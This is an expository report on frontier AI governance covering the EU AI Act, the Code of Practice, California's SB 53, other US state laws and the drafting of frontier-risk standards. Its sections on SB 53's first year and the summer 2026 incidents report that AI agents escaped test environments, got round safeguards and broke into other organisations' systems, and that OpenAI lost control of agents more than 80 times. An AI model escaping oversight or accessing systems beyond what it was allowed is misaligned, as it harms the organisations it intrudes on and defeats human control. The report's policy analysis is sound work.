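The EU's AI Act of 2024 has one set of rules for AI systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and another for the general-purpose models on which many systems run. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent built on another company's model therefore involves two regulated objects, often with a different company responsible for each.

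The strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if a developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train the model, and the European Commission can designate other models. Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 has required their providers to:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it on purpose, and document the results;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at the level of the Union;
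- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and the machines it runs on against attack.

The evaluations must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Existing testing guidance falls well short of a full set of such protocols, so for now this mostly means using the best methods available and being able to defend the choice. Article 55 doesn't mention safety frameworks or thresholds, which entered EU law indirectly through the Code of Practice.

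### The Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for the Commission, which published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety chapter is specific to models with systemic risk, and its ten commitments follow the Seoul outline closely.

Under the code, a signatory writes a framework, identifies and analyses each model's systemic risks, and decides whether those risks are acceptable. It may go ahead with development, release or use only if they are. The Seoul commitments let companies choose which severe risks to cover, but the code requires every signatory to assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code also requires a safety margin for uncertainty, which many company frameworks lacked.

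Signatories send the AI Office their framework and a report on each model. The public may see only a summary, and only where publishing it helps people assess or reduce the risks. Under the Seoul commitments, by contrast, the public document came first and governments could receive further detail. Outside researchers may therefore learn less from the code than from a good voluntary framework, though regulators learn much more.

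The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

More than two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

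Developers must meet the duties in Article 55 whether or not they sign the code. A signatory can rely on the code to show that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign, like Meta, has to show compliance by other adequate means, which the Commission assesses. Refusing to sign therefore saves a developer little work, since it must still assess its risks and also persuade the Commission that its own method is sound.

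### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties applied for a year before the Commission gained the power, on 2 August 2026, to fine providers for breaking them. The Commission can now also demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a provider to reduce a risk. It can restrict a model's availability in the EU or order the provider to withdraw it. A fine can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

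The European Commission can insist on testing a model, whereas a safety institute needs the developer's agreement. None of the commitments of 2023 and 2024 gave an outsider comparable powers. It is unclear whether the Commission will use this power well, because its evaluators face the same measurement problems as everyone else. If its results differ from the company's, the Commission will have to explain to a court why its own are better.

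### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The code is meant to serve until European standards are ready. Under EU product law, the Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard that spells out a legal requirement in detail. If the Commission accepts the standard and cites it in the Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard. A company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. The code doesn't give this presumption, so a signatory carries more legal risk than a company that can follow a harmonised standard.

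The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC do this work for AI in a joint committee, JTC 21. The current request, M/613, concerns the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems in fields such as hiring, credit and education. Nannini and colleagues list seven main drafts: one each on quality management, risk management, cybersecurity, data quality and bias, and two that are parts of a "trustworthiness framework".

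The committee is far behind schedule. The Commission first asked for standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. By early 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues, only the draft on quality management had completed its public enquiry, and the other six were still confidential working drafts. CEN and CENELEC decided to publish six of the most delayed drafts after a positive enquiry vote, without a further formal vote, and aimed to finish by the end of 2026. Skipping the formal vote saves months but removes countries' last chance to catch a mistake. Even after publication, the standards give no presumption of conformity until the Commission has cited them.

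In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, partly because the delay would have left companies to meet the high-risk rules without standards. The National Law Review reported that the package entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028. The dates for the duties on general-purpose models did not change.

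ISO/IEC 42001 does not fill the gap, although many companies already hold certificates under it. Only standards cited by the Commission create a presumption of conformity with the Act, and the Commission has not cited this one. ISO/IEC 42001 also lets an organisation largely choose its own objectives for managing AI, while the Act requires each high-risk system to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. JTC 21 therefore wrote its own quality management standard, prEN 18286. The committee is willing to adopt international standards where they fit, and its supporting drafts include an ISO/IEC standard on logging.

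M/613 does not cover the duties in Article 55. The Act also allows the Commission to request standards for general-purpose models, but the list of sources Nannini and colleagues used in April 2026 includes no such request or draft. They used the Code of Practice for these models. Even if a request comes soon, the first harmonised standard for frontier models is probably years away, because JTC 21 has needed a long time for subjects that experts understand better.

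### California's SB 53

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down in an emergency, and would have clarified liability for harm. He then convened a group of experts, who recommended a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). This led to SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026.

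California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing their approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and internal use of their models.

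The law concerns catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a mass-casualty weapon, carries out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evades control.

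Several provisions answer weaknesses in the voluntary commitments:

- Before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and the extent to which outsiders took part.
- It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The Seoul text let companies decide when to assess a model before release.
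- If it materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A company that quietly loosened a threshold, as Zhu found several had done, could now face a penalty. But it could still release a model under the looser threshold before it published the reasons.
- It may black out trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.
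- It may not retaliate against employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law.

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A developer that breaks these publication or reporting duties, misleads the public about its compliance, or fails to follow its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

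### What SB 53 says about standards

The first of the ten subjects is how the company incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. This is close to the fifth Seoul commitment and just as open-ended. A developer must describe its approach to standards, but the law doesn't name any or require the company to adopt one. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) confirms in its analysis that the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures, and in a version on its website calls it a "very light-touch approach".

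Still, once ISO and IEC publish a standard on frontier risk, the clause will require every large developer to explain in a legally binding document what it does with that standard. A company that claimed to follow the standard and didn't would breach its own framework.

The law mentions standards in one other provision. From January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", taking into account widely accepted national and international standards.

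SB 53 also has a narrower version of the European presumption. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose rules on incident reporting are at least as strict as California's. A developer that chooses to follow it counts as complying with the state's reporting rules. The mechanism covers only incident reporting and federal documents, so an ISO standard couldn't qualify by itself. But Californian lawmakers evidently accept that a developer can satisfy state law by following rules written by another body, and they could extend this approach to frameworks.

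### The first year of SB 53

From the start, enforcement depended on outsiders noticing possible violations. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI treated as capable of enabling significant cyber harm. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for such high-risk models and that the group believed the company had not kept its commitments. A year earlier this would have been a dispute about reputation, but under SB 53 the exact wording of a company's framework matters in court. That gives developers a reason to keep their commitments, but also to make them vaguer.

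In the same month, Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* noted that the state's official system for reporting incidents was not yet available, so companies had to use contact details on a website. It also advised company lawyers to settle what it means to "discover" an incident, since the law sets a reporting deadline of 15 days from discovery but doesn't define the term.

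The more serious problem emerged over the summer, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. SB 53 generally requires a report of a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The same condition applies to theft of model weights, which the European code treats as reportable in itself. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that advocates of stricter rules wanted a lower reporting threshold so that the law would cover the hackings. OpenAI itself asked for amendments in August, including compulsory monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

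California Attorney General Rob Bonta relied on older laws when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its attack on the company Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes a claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law, a public nuisance claim, and a request for penalties of $2,500 per violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on the claims. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

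Part of the case is that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive. The FTC could already pursue a broken voluntary commitment on the same grounds, so on this point the new statute may have added less than its supporters hoped.

The fullest assessment of SB 53 so far is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. It presents the law as a way out of an "evidence dilemma", in which early government action may entrench bad rules but waiting leaves people exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management, but requires them to disclose the evidence and lets public bodies check it. The report credits the law with inspiring similar ones in New York and Illinois, and calls it a critical first step.

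It also identifies what California still needs: more people and organisations able to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to AI systems that automate AI research. The state has yet to settle some basic choices, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework has to be, and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. Developers can hardly know whether their frameworks comply until the state decides how detailed they must be.

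The report discloses that several contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the Californian office that administers the law. They have inside knowledge of the subject but also a stake in it. Public evidence on the law's first year is also limited, because the state's first anonymised summary of incident reports is not due until 2027.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was more demanding when it was introduced in 2025. That version required large developers to have a written safety and security protocol before releasing a frontier model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee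 the developers. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 includes the same framework duty and adds independent audits from 2028. The audits address one of the weaknesses that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a campaign group, finds in California's law. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without a systematic way to verify compliance, the state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

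An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests in its framework and stopped where it said it would, but has no agreed basis for deciding that the tests were too easy or the stopping point too high. A standard would have to supply that basis.

### One Seoul promise in three texts

The promise made in Seoul to set thresholds for severe risk reappears in both the European code and SB 53. The legal wording below comes from METR's comparison of company frameworks, which shows the two passages side by side.

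| | Seoul commitments | EU Code of Practice, Measure 4.1 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated | For each systemic risk, define "measurable" tiers based on capabilities, at least one of which the model has not reached | Describe the approach to "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk |
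| Who sets the level | The company, with input from trusted actors | The company, subject to assessment by the AI Office | The company |
| Who checks | The company | The AI Office, which can test the model itself | The Attorney General, in court |
| Sanction | None | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act; restriction or withdrawal of the model | Up to $1 million per violation |

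The promise became more precise in the EU's code but, if anything, less precise in California's SB 53. If a developer's framework says the developer will act when a model gives "significant help" to someone building a biological weapon, that is probably enough for SB 53, which requires a description. Under the code, the AI Office could ask how the company measures significant help, and the company would need an answer. The code also usefully requires a tier that the model has not yet reached, so a developer whose model has passed every threshold in its framework must write a new one.

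Neither text specifies where the threshold should lie. A developer could satisfy the wording of Measure 4.1 with a measurable tier set far too high, although the AI Office could still object that the risk is unacceptable under the Act.

The laws differ more in their penalties than in their wording. For a developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion, the maximum European fine is $600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.005 per cent of that revenue. In California, a large developer therefore has more to fear from the publicity of a lawsuit than from the fine.

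### Leaving the technical content to standards

Lawmakers have good reasons not to write tests into a statute, since benchmarks soon stop being useful and legislatures amend laws slowly. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 on these grounds. It argues that disclosure leaves room for experiment, and that a state can avoid inventing arbitrary standards by pointing to existing national and international ones. A shared standard would also let developers prepare the same evidence for regulators in the EU, California and New York.

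The argument is strongest where a standard exists, but none existed for frontier risk when the duty took effect. In California, the companies the law is supposed to restrain therefore have to fill the gap. ARI accepts that developers have much of the expertise but objects that those who benefit from weak oversight "cannot write the rules that bind them". Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. According to ARI's 2025 paper, Newsom himself said the bill "does a little, not enough".

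The opposite danger appeared in Europe, where the legislature insisted on proper standards for high-risk systems. The standards came late, and the rules were delayed with them. A company that wants the rules delayed therefore has an incentive to let the committee's work drag on, whether or not any company has done so.

The Code of Practice is the best evidence that there is a quicker way than formal standardization. It took about ten months to write, while JTC 21 had not finished its work after three years. The Code was quicker partly because it lets each signatory decide how much risk is acceptable, which is the hardest question. That decision belongs more to elected politicians than to engineers, but neither the AI Act nor SB 53 defines an acceptable level.

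The AI Act, unlike SB 53, provides a fallback if no standard arrives. The Commission can adopt its own technical rules, called "common specifications", if the standards bodies refuse its request for a standard or miss the deadline. For frontier models, the Commission would first have to request a standard.

Newer American proposals would set minimum requirements for the companies' frameworks. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill summarised by Rep. Trahan's office (2026), would do this and also require companies to undergo a yearly independent audit. ARI (2026) also wants the federal government to hold every framework to minimum standards. OpenAI's plan, as the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes it, would write the three states' laws into federal law and then bar the states from making their own. That would give developers one set of rules, but if Congress copied the state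 laws as they stand, the federal law wouldn't specify what a framework must achieve either.

A federal law looked unlikely in late 2026. President Trump issued an order in December 2025 to discourage state AI rules, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the federal government as actively opposing the states' efforts. But only Congress can override state law on this subject, and Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, thought it would not do so soon.

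California has begun to move away from letting each company set its own standards. In a November 2026 report, its Government Operations Agency recommended that the state set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency. These would refer to national and international standards, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Licensed independent verifiers, for whom the state had created a legal framework in September, would turn the state's standards into test procedures, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The agency also proposed that companies report most incidents within 48 hours, and any loss of control even if nobody is hurt.

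The recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts, and it was due to return on 7 December. Wiblin notes that an ordinary law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. Lawmakers could shorten the wait with a two-thirds majority or a special session, but the state would still have to write the standards or find a body that had already drafted some.

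## Drafting the first frontier AI risk standard, 2026

In June 2026 the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), an American body, opened a project on managing the risks of frontier AI. No standards body had yet published a standard on frontier risk by November 2026, when Californian officials recommended that state rules refer to national and international standards.

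### The INCITS project

ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) announced the project INCITS 594202x, "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI", on 16 June and invited companies, officials, academics and civil-society groups to take part. ANSI has accredited INCITS to write American standards. The "202x" is a placeholder for the year of publication. The framework concerns the most advanced general-purpose systems and the distinct dangers they may pose to public safety and security, such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and should cover the whole risk-management process.

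The word "unique" suggests that the standard will leave discrimination, privacy and other familiar problems to existing documents. A "framework" usually describes a process, so the finished text may have developers set their own thresholds instead of specifying any.

Rohit Israni, who runs CertientAI, chairs the INCITS committee on AI. ANSI's announcement quotes him and Chris Meserole, the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, but doesn't say who proposed the project. The programme for an ANSI conference in July, *Accelerating the Digital Economy through AI and Quantum* (2026), says the framework draws on the risk management processes that leading developers have published. Meserole moderated the conference's panel on the framework, with speakers from Microsoft, the standards agency NIST and the University of California, Berkeley.

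The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, also has plenty of material to contribute. It published technical reports on thresholds, capability assessments, safeguards and outside assessments in 2025, and another on cyber risks in February 2026. All this suggests that the Forum has a large role, but it does not prove that the Forum proposed the project or is writing the text.

The conference programme misleadingly called the framework "newly approved". ANSI had still been looking for people to help develop it six weeks earlier, so the approval can only have been for starting the project. ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026), a report on the conference, mentions no draft text or completion date. Speakers were still discussing basic design questions, such as whether capability thresholds and threat modelling (working out who might cause harm and how) could make up for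 missing data. They also discussed how to assess conformity when developers keep updating and retraining a system, since a certificate for one version may be little evidence that a later version conforms.

### From an American draft to an international one

The same INCITS committee advises on the American position in SC 42, according to INCITS's *AI*. Its members could therefore draft the American standard and then recommend that the United States propose it internationally.

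The usual way to do this is to propose a new project. The *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), from SC 42's parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, reports 49 participating members, ten more than in August 2024. If all of them voted, the United States would need 33 votes and experts from at least five countries. Other countries could then freely rewrite the American text during drafting.

The United States could instead wait for INCITS to finish the text, then have it submitted through the adoption procedure in the new ISO and IEC rulebook. This would skip international drafting, and the ballots would take at least 22 weeks, or 16 if the enquiry led to no technical changes, compared with 38 for an ordinary project. But if only the 49 participating members voted at the enquiry stage, 13 votes against would defeat the text. Countries that had no part in writing it would have less reason to support it,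 especially after the US government announced that it wanted to dominate international AI standards. SC 42's chair and committee manager are both American, but they could not make up for a lack of votes.

National bodies also adopt international standards. INCITS adopted ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk, without changes (INCITS, 2023). If SC 42 finished a frontier standard first, INCITS could adopt that too.

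SC 42 also has a related project at an earlier stage. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026) introduces Gealy, of the French non-profit SaferAI, as the leader of a new preliminary work item on the safety of AI models, systems and applications. The item covers more than frontier AI. The committee will have to cancel it if it doesn't become a formal proposal within 24 months. Gealy also edits SC 42's planned standard on testing text-generating systems and co-edits the European standard on AI risk management. His work on all three could help keep the texts consistent. The preliminary work item would also be an obvious place for the United States to offer its draft.

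Until then, frontier risk had hardly figured in SC 42's plans. In September 2025 the committee had 61 active projects, and the new areas it listed included generative AI risks and incident reporting. ISO describes the incident reporting project, ISO/IEC 25870, as a set of data elements for reports, with a working draft ready. It could help developers that must report the same incident in California, New York and the EU. The business plan mentions artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks, only as a possible topic for five or more years ahead, listed by a working group with a Chinese convenor.

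In China, the risk framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in 2025 covers many of the same topics as the INCITS project, although neither organisation is a standards body. In November 2026, the World Internet Conference's largely Chinese group recommended that, where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, developers set capability thresholds in advance and test for dangerous capabilities before deployment. American developers' frameworks describe much the same process. Chinese and American experts might therefore agree on the steps in a standard even if their governments disagreed about where to set the thresholds.

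### The standards summit in Seoul

ISO, IEC and ITU held their first International AI Standards Summit in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025, six months before the INCITS announcement. The summit followed a United Nations call to improve AI governance through international standards (The Auditor, 2024). ISO expected more than 300 participants from 65 countries, according to its *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025). Attendance was by personal invitation, according to Tech.eu's *The Seoul Statement paves the way for European AI standards* (2025).

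The three organisations' Seoul Statement is separate from the safety commitments that companies made in the same city in 2024. It called AI "an opportunity to advance the well-being of humanity" and included safety among six qualities of a good digital future, alongside openness and fairness. ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025) lists four commitments. The first is to include "socio-technical dimensions" in standards, which techUK, a British trade association that attended, says means reflecting how people develop, use and experience AI in practice. The second is to better understand how standards and human rights affect each other. Neither deals with the severe risks of frontier models.

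Even a statement devoted to frontier risk would not have started a project by itself. Fort points out that ISO and IEC do not set their own agenda, so one of their members or partners has to propose the work.

### What could change before publication

If the INCITS project takes the usual 18 to 36 months, it will finish between December 2027 and June 2029. SC 42's record suggests that an international version would take close to 36 months or longer. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) gives the dates of the committee's early decisions on three well-known AI standards, which can be compared with the standards' publication dates.

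| Standard | Early decision | Publication | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, management systems | Project plan approved, October 2020 | December 2023 | 38 months |
| ISO/IEC 42005, impact assessment | Agreement to hold a ballot on the proposal, April 2022 | May 2025 | 37 months |
| ISO/IEC 42006, requirements for auditors | Agreement to hold a ballot on the proposal, autumn 2022 | July 2025 | About 33 months |

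An American standard does not have to go through the international stages, so INCITS may be faster. Any later adoption by SC 42 would take more time.

Models may change a great deal in that time. One measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Suppose it keeps doubling every four months. There would be 4.5 doublings in 18 months and 9 in 36 months, so models would complete tasks 2^4.5 ≈ 23 times as long by December 2027 and 2^9 = 512 times as long by June 2029. The result depends heavily on the assumed doubling time:

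| Doubling time | Growth after 18 months | Growth after 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 64 times | 4,096 times |
| 4 months | 23 times | 512 times |
| 7 months | 6 times | 35 times |
| 12 months | 3 times | 8 times |

The starting point is uncertain too. In June 2026, METR estimated 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol under its usual scoring rule, with a range of 5 to 40 hours. Growth by a factor of 23 would raise the 11.3-hour estimate to about 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, and growth by a factor of 512 would raise it to nearly three working years. Including METR's range, the forecast runs from about 110 hours in December 2027 to more than 20,000 hours in June 2029.

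The trend may also not continue at a steady rate. It could slow if developers run short of money, chips or electricity, or if governments restrain them, and it could speed up if AI systems do more of the research. Evaluators will also find it hard to confirm the longest horizons, because they would need many tasks that take a skilled person months or years and still have a clear right answer. A model that can work on a task 512 times as long isn't 512 times as dangerous, because an attacker may need help with only one short step, and a model that can write software for weeks may still give poor advice in a biology laboratory.

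Still, the calculation shows how quickly a fixed technical limit could become useless. If the drafters decided in June 2026 to require extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, the leading models would pass that limit after about seven months, long before the standard appeared. This assumes that their time horizon starts at 11.3 hours and doubles every four months. The requirement would then apply to every leading model, whether or not it was dangerous. A much higher limit would allow for growth, but if progress then slowed, no model would reach it and the requirement would have no effect.

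It makes sense to separate the acceptable level of harm, which can stay the same for years, from the technical measures, which need frequent revision. If a committee decided that a model may add at most five expected deaths a year, that limit would mean the same thing as models improved, but the tests and capability levels used to show that a developer has kept within it would change. The World Internet Conference's report avoids one such technical measure, a fixed amount of computing power, in its definition of frontier AI because the frontier keeps moving.

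### Ways to go faster

The speakers at ANSI's conference discussed writing the standard abstractly enough to last. A requirement to "test for dangerous capabilities using current methods" would still apply after almost any technical change. However, two auditors could disagree about whether a developer had met it, and vague wording was the main weakness of the voluntary commitments.

A better solution would be a stable main text with annexes that change often. The main text would require developers to set thresholds, keep a safety margin and stop if they exceeded a limit, while the annexes would list the accepted tests and scores. But even with yearly revisions, task length would increase eightfold between editions if it doubled every four months. If each revision needed a full set of ballots, the annexes would fall further behind.

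The committee could leave the annexes to a small group of experts. ISO already has a maintenance agency that updates its list of country codes without a new vote on the whole standard. But adding a country code is mostly administrative, while replacing the test for biological risk could decide whether a company may release its most valuable product. The group would hold much of the power over the standard, so countries would probably fight over who sits in it instead of over the text.

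A weaker type of document is also quicker to approve. If all 49 participating members of SC 42 voted, a Technical Specification would still need 33 votes, but the subcommittee could publish it without an enquiry among all national bodies. A Publicly Available Specification would need only 25 votes, so it could pass with 24 countries against it, perhaps including China or most of the EU. That may be acceptable for a test method that laboratories want to try out, since the document is temporary. But it would be a poor basis for a risk limit that every developer is supposed to respect, because the countries that voted against it could reasonably refuse to apply it.

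The adoption procedure described above keeps the usual votes but gives other countries less influence over the content. They can comment on the finished text, approve it or reject it, but by then the original drafters have settled its structure and most of its definitions. A country that would have accepted the standard with different definitions may vote against it.

Drafting outside the formal bodies has similar disadvantages if only a few companies take part. NIST is trying a more open process called Zero Drafts. It collects views from the public, writes a thorough preliminary text, revises it after more comments and then offers it to a standards body. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026) says the aim is to speed up standards work and broaden participation. Anyone can comment without joining a committee, but NIST decides which comments to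 accept.

Drafting has been slow so far. NIST (2025) asked for comments by 12 September 2025 on an outline for a standard on testing AI. The first full document in the series came out in July 2026 and covered public documentation of models and data sets, an easier subject than testing. NIST still had to revise it and find a standards body to take it up. The EU's Code of Practice was drafted faster, but it had a legal deadline and the Commission's backing.

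These methods can shorten the ballots and the writing, but they can't produce missing evidence. If experts don't know how much a model's advice increases the risk of an attack, a faster procedure only gives them less time to find out. For frontier AI, the most promising approach is probably to put the developer's duties, which change slowly, in a full standard and the tests in Technical Specifications. The duties would then have the broad support they need, and a committee could replace an outdated test without reopening the full standard.

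### Who takes part

Participation in standards work is formally open, but it takes a lot of time. According to ITU's 2025 governance report, staff of large technology companies spend up to 80 hours a week on it, a figure that presumably combines several people. A charity with one expert could follow only a few of SC 42's 61 projects. The committee listed "call fatigue" among its problems, and organisers have changed how they schedule calls.

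Reading the finished standards also costs money. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a paper on AI governance, reports that the fourteen AI standards ISO had produced by summer 2022 cost about $2,500 in total, or roughly $180 each. That is trivial for Google, but less so for a campaign group or a university department in a poor country.

Large companies are prominent on the American committee. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* lists IBM, Intel, Lockheed Martin, Microsoft and Nvidia among the participants, as well as a Taiwanese research institute. Three of the committee's four officers came from Google, Microsoft and the consultancy Accenture. These lists date from 2024, and other people may have joined the frontier project since.

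Developing countries make up about a third of SC 42's members, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1, but hold a much smaller share of its leadership posts. People from outside rich countries held only two of the 19 posts in its 2025 list of officers, one from China and one from South Africa. Many national bodies miss the main meetings. More than 35 attended in Singapore in April 2026, IDM reported, while SC 42 had 75 participating and observing members the previous autumn. About half of the attendees at recent meetings joined online, which reduces the cost but doesn't help a country that has no expert to send.

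Civil society has some part in this work. SaferAI, a small organisation, leads SC 42's preliminary work on safety, which shows that one well-prepared expert can have considerable influence. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI at the Seoul AI Standards Summit* (2025) describes a human rights organisation's part in the Seoul meeting. Outside organisations can also work with SC 42 as "liaisons", which can contribute ideas but not vote. SC 42 had more than 85 of them. The OECD used its contacts with the committee to propose a project that is now under way.

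The main argument for giving developers a large role is that they know the most about frontier models. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum called the companies' frameworks a "novel risk management instrument" and said they often use far more sophisticated threat modelling than risk management for other kinds of AI. A committee without developers could easily write requirements that are impossible to meet, or specify tests that are no longer informative about the latest models.

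However, using the developers' frameworks as the starting point limits what a standard can achieve. Stelling and colleagues calculated that even a company that copied the best existing passage on every point would score little more than half the maximum on their risk management criteria. The INCITS drafters would have to add a good deal that no developer has yet promised. Some of the knowledge they need lies outside these companies, for instance with the safety institutes, independent evaluators such as METR, and engineers who have managed risk in aviation or nuclear power.

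Expertise also doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much risk the public should bear. *Regulatory Markets* argues that making standards bodies more open would not solve this problem, because private bodies that do not answer to the public should not settle political questions. It contrasts AI with steam boilers, which everyone agrees should not explode. The contrast only partly holds for frontier AI. Nearly everyone agrees that a model should not help cause an epidemic, so engineers can reasonably write the tests for that danger. People disagree much more about how large a risk is worth taking for the benefits of a new model, and developers have a financial interest in the answer.

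A standard could leave that number to governments. The Eurocodes, Europe's standards for designing buildings and bridges, prescribe common methods of calculation but let each country choose certain safety values in a national annex. The same approach would make agreement on a frontier standard easier, since delegations would not have to settle the limit among themselves. But unlike a bridge, a model released under one country's lenient limit can help an attacker anywhere.

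## New commitments after the incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their AI agents had entered other organisations' systems without authorisation during testing. In September, several heads of AI companies called for slower development (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). Between then and December, governments and developers produced four texts: a joint statement at the United Nations, an accord at the White House, a declaration in Paris and a set of principles negotiated in Britain.

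### The joint statement at the United Nations

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the statement during the UN General Assembly. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), dated 21 September, the signatories are leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission. The Dutch government's version of the next day had 21 countries. The leaders referred to recent cases in which AI systems had got round testing safeguards and gained access to real systems, and they made three demands:

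- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

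Only a government can compel a company to test, so the word "mandatory" is odd in a demand addressed to companies. Eight of the 20 countries belong to the EU, whose AI Act already requires evaluations from developers that offer the most capable models there. The other 12 have less leverage. Of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments, only Cohere, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute have their headquarters in a country on the first list.

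The third demand is the most ambitious, but an institution can convene states over a crossed threshold only if those states have agreed on what the threshold is. Ministers set out to propose shared thresholds at Seoul in 2024 but never did. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out that the new statement doesn't specify any thresholds either, and that it doesn't create a UN agency or a compulsory testing scheme.

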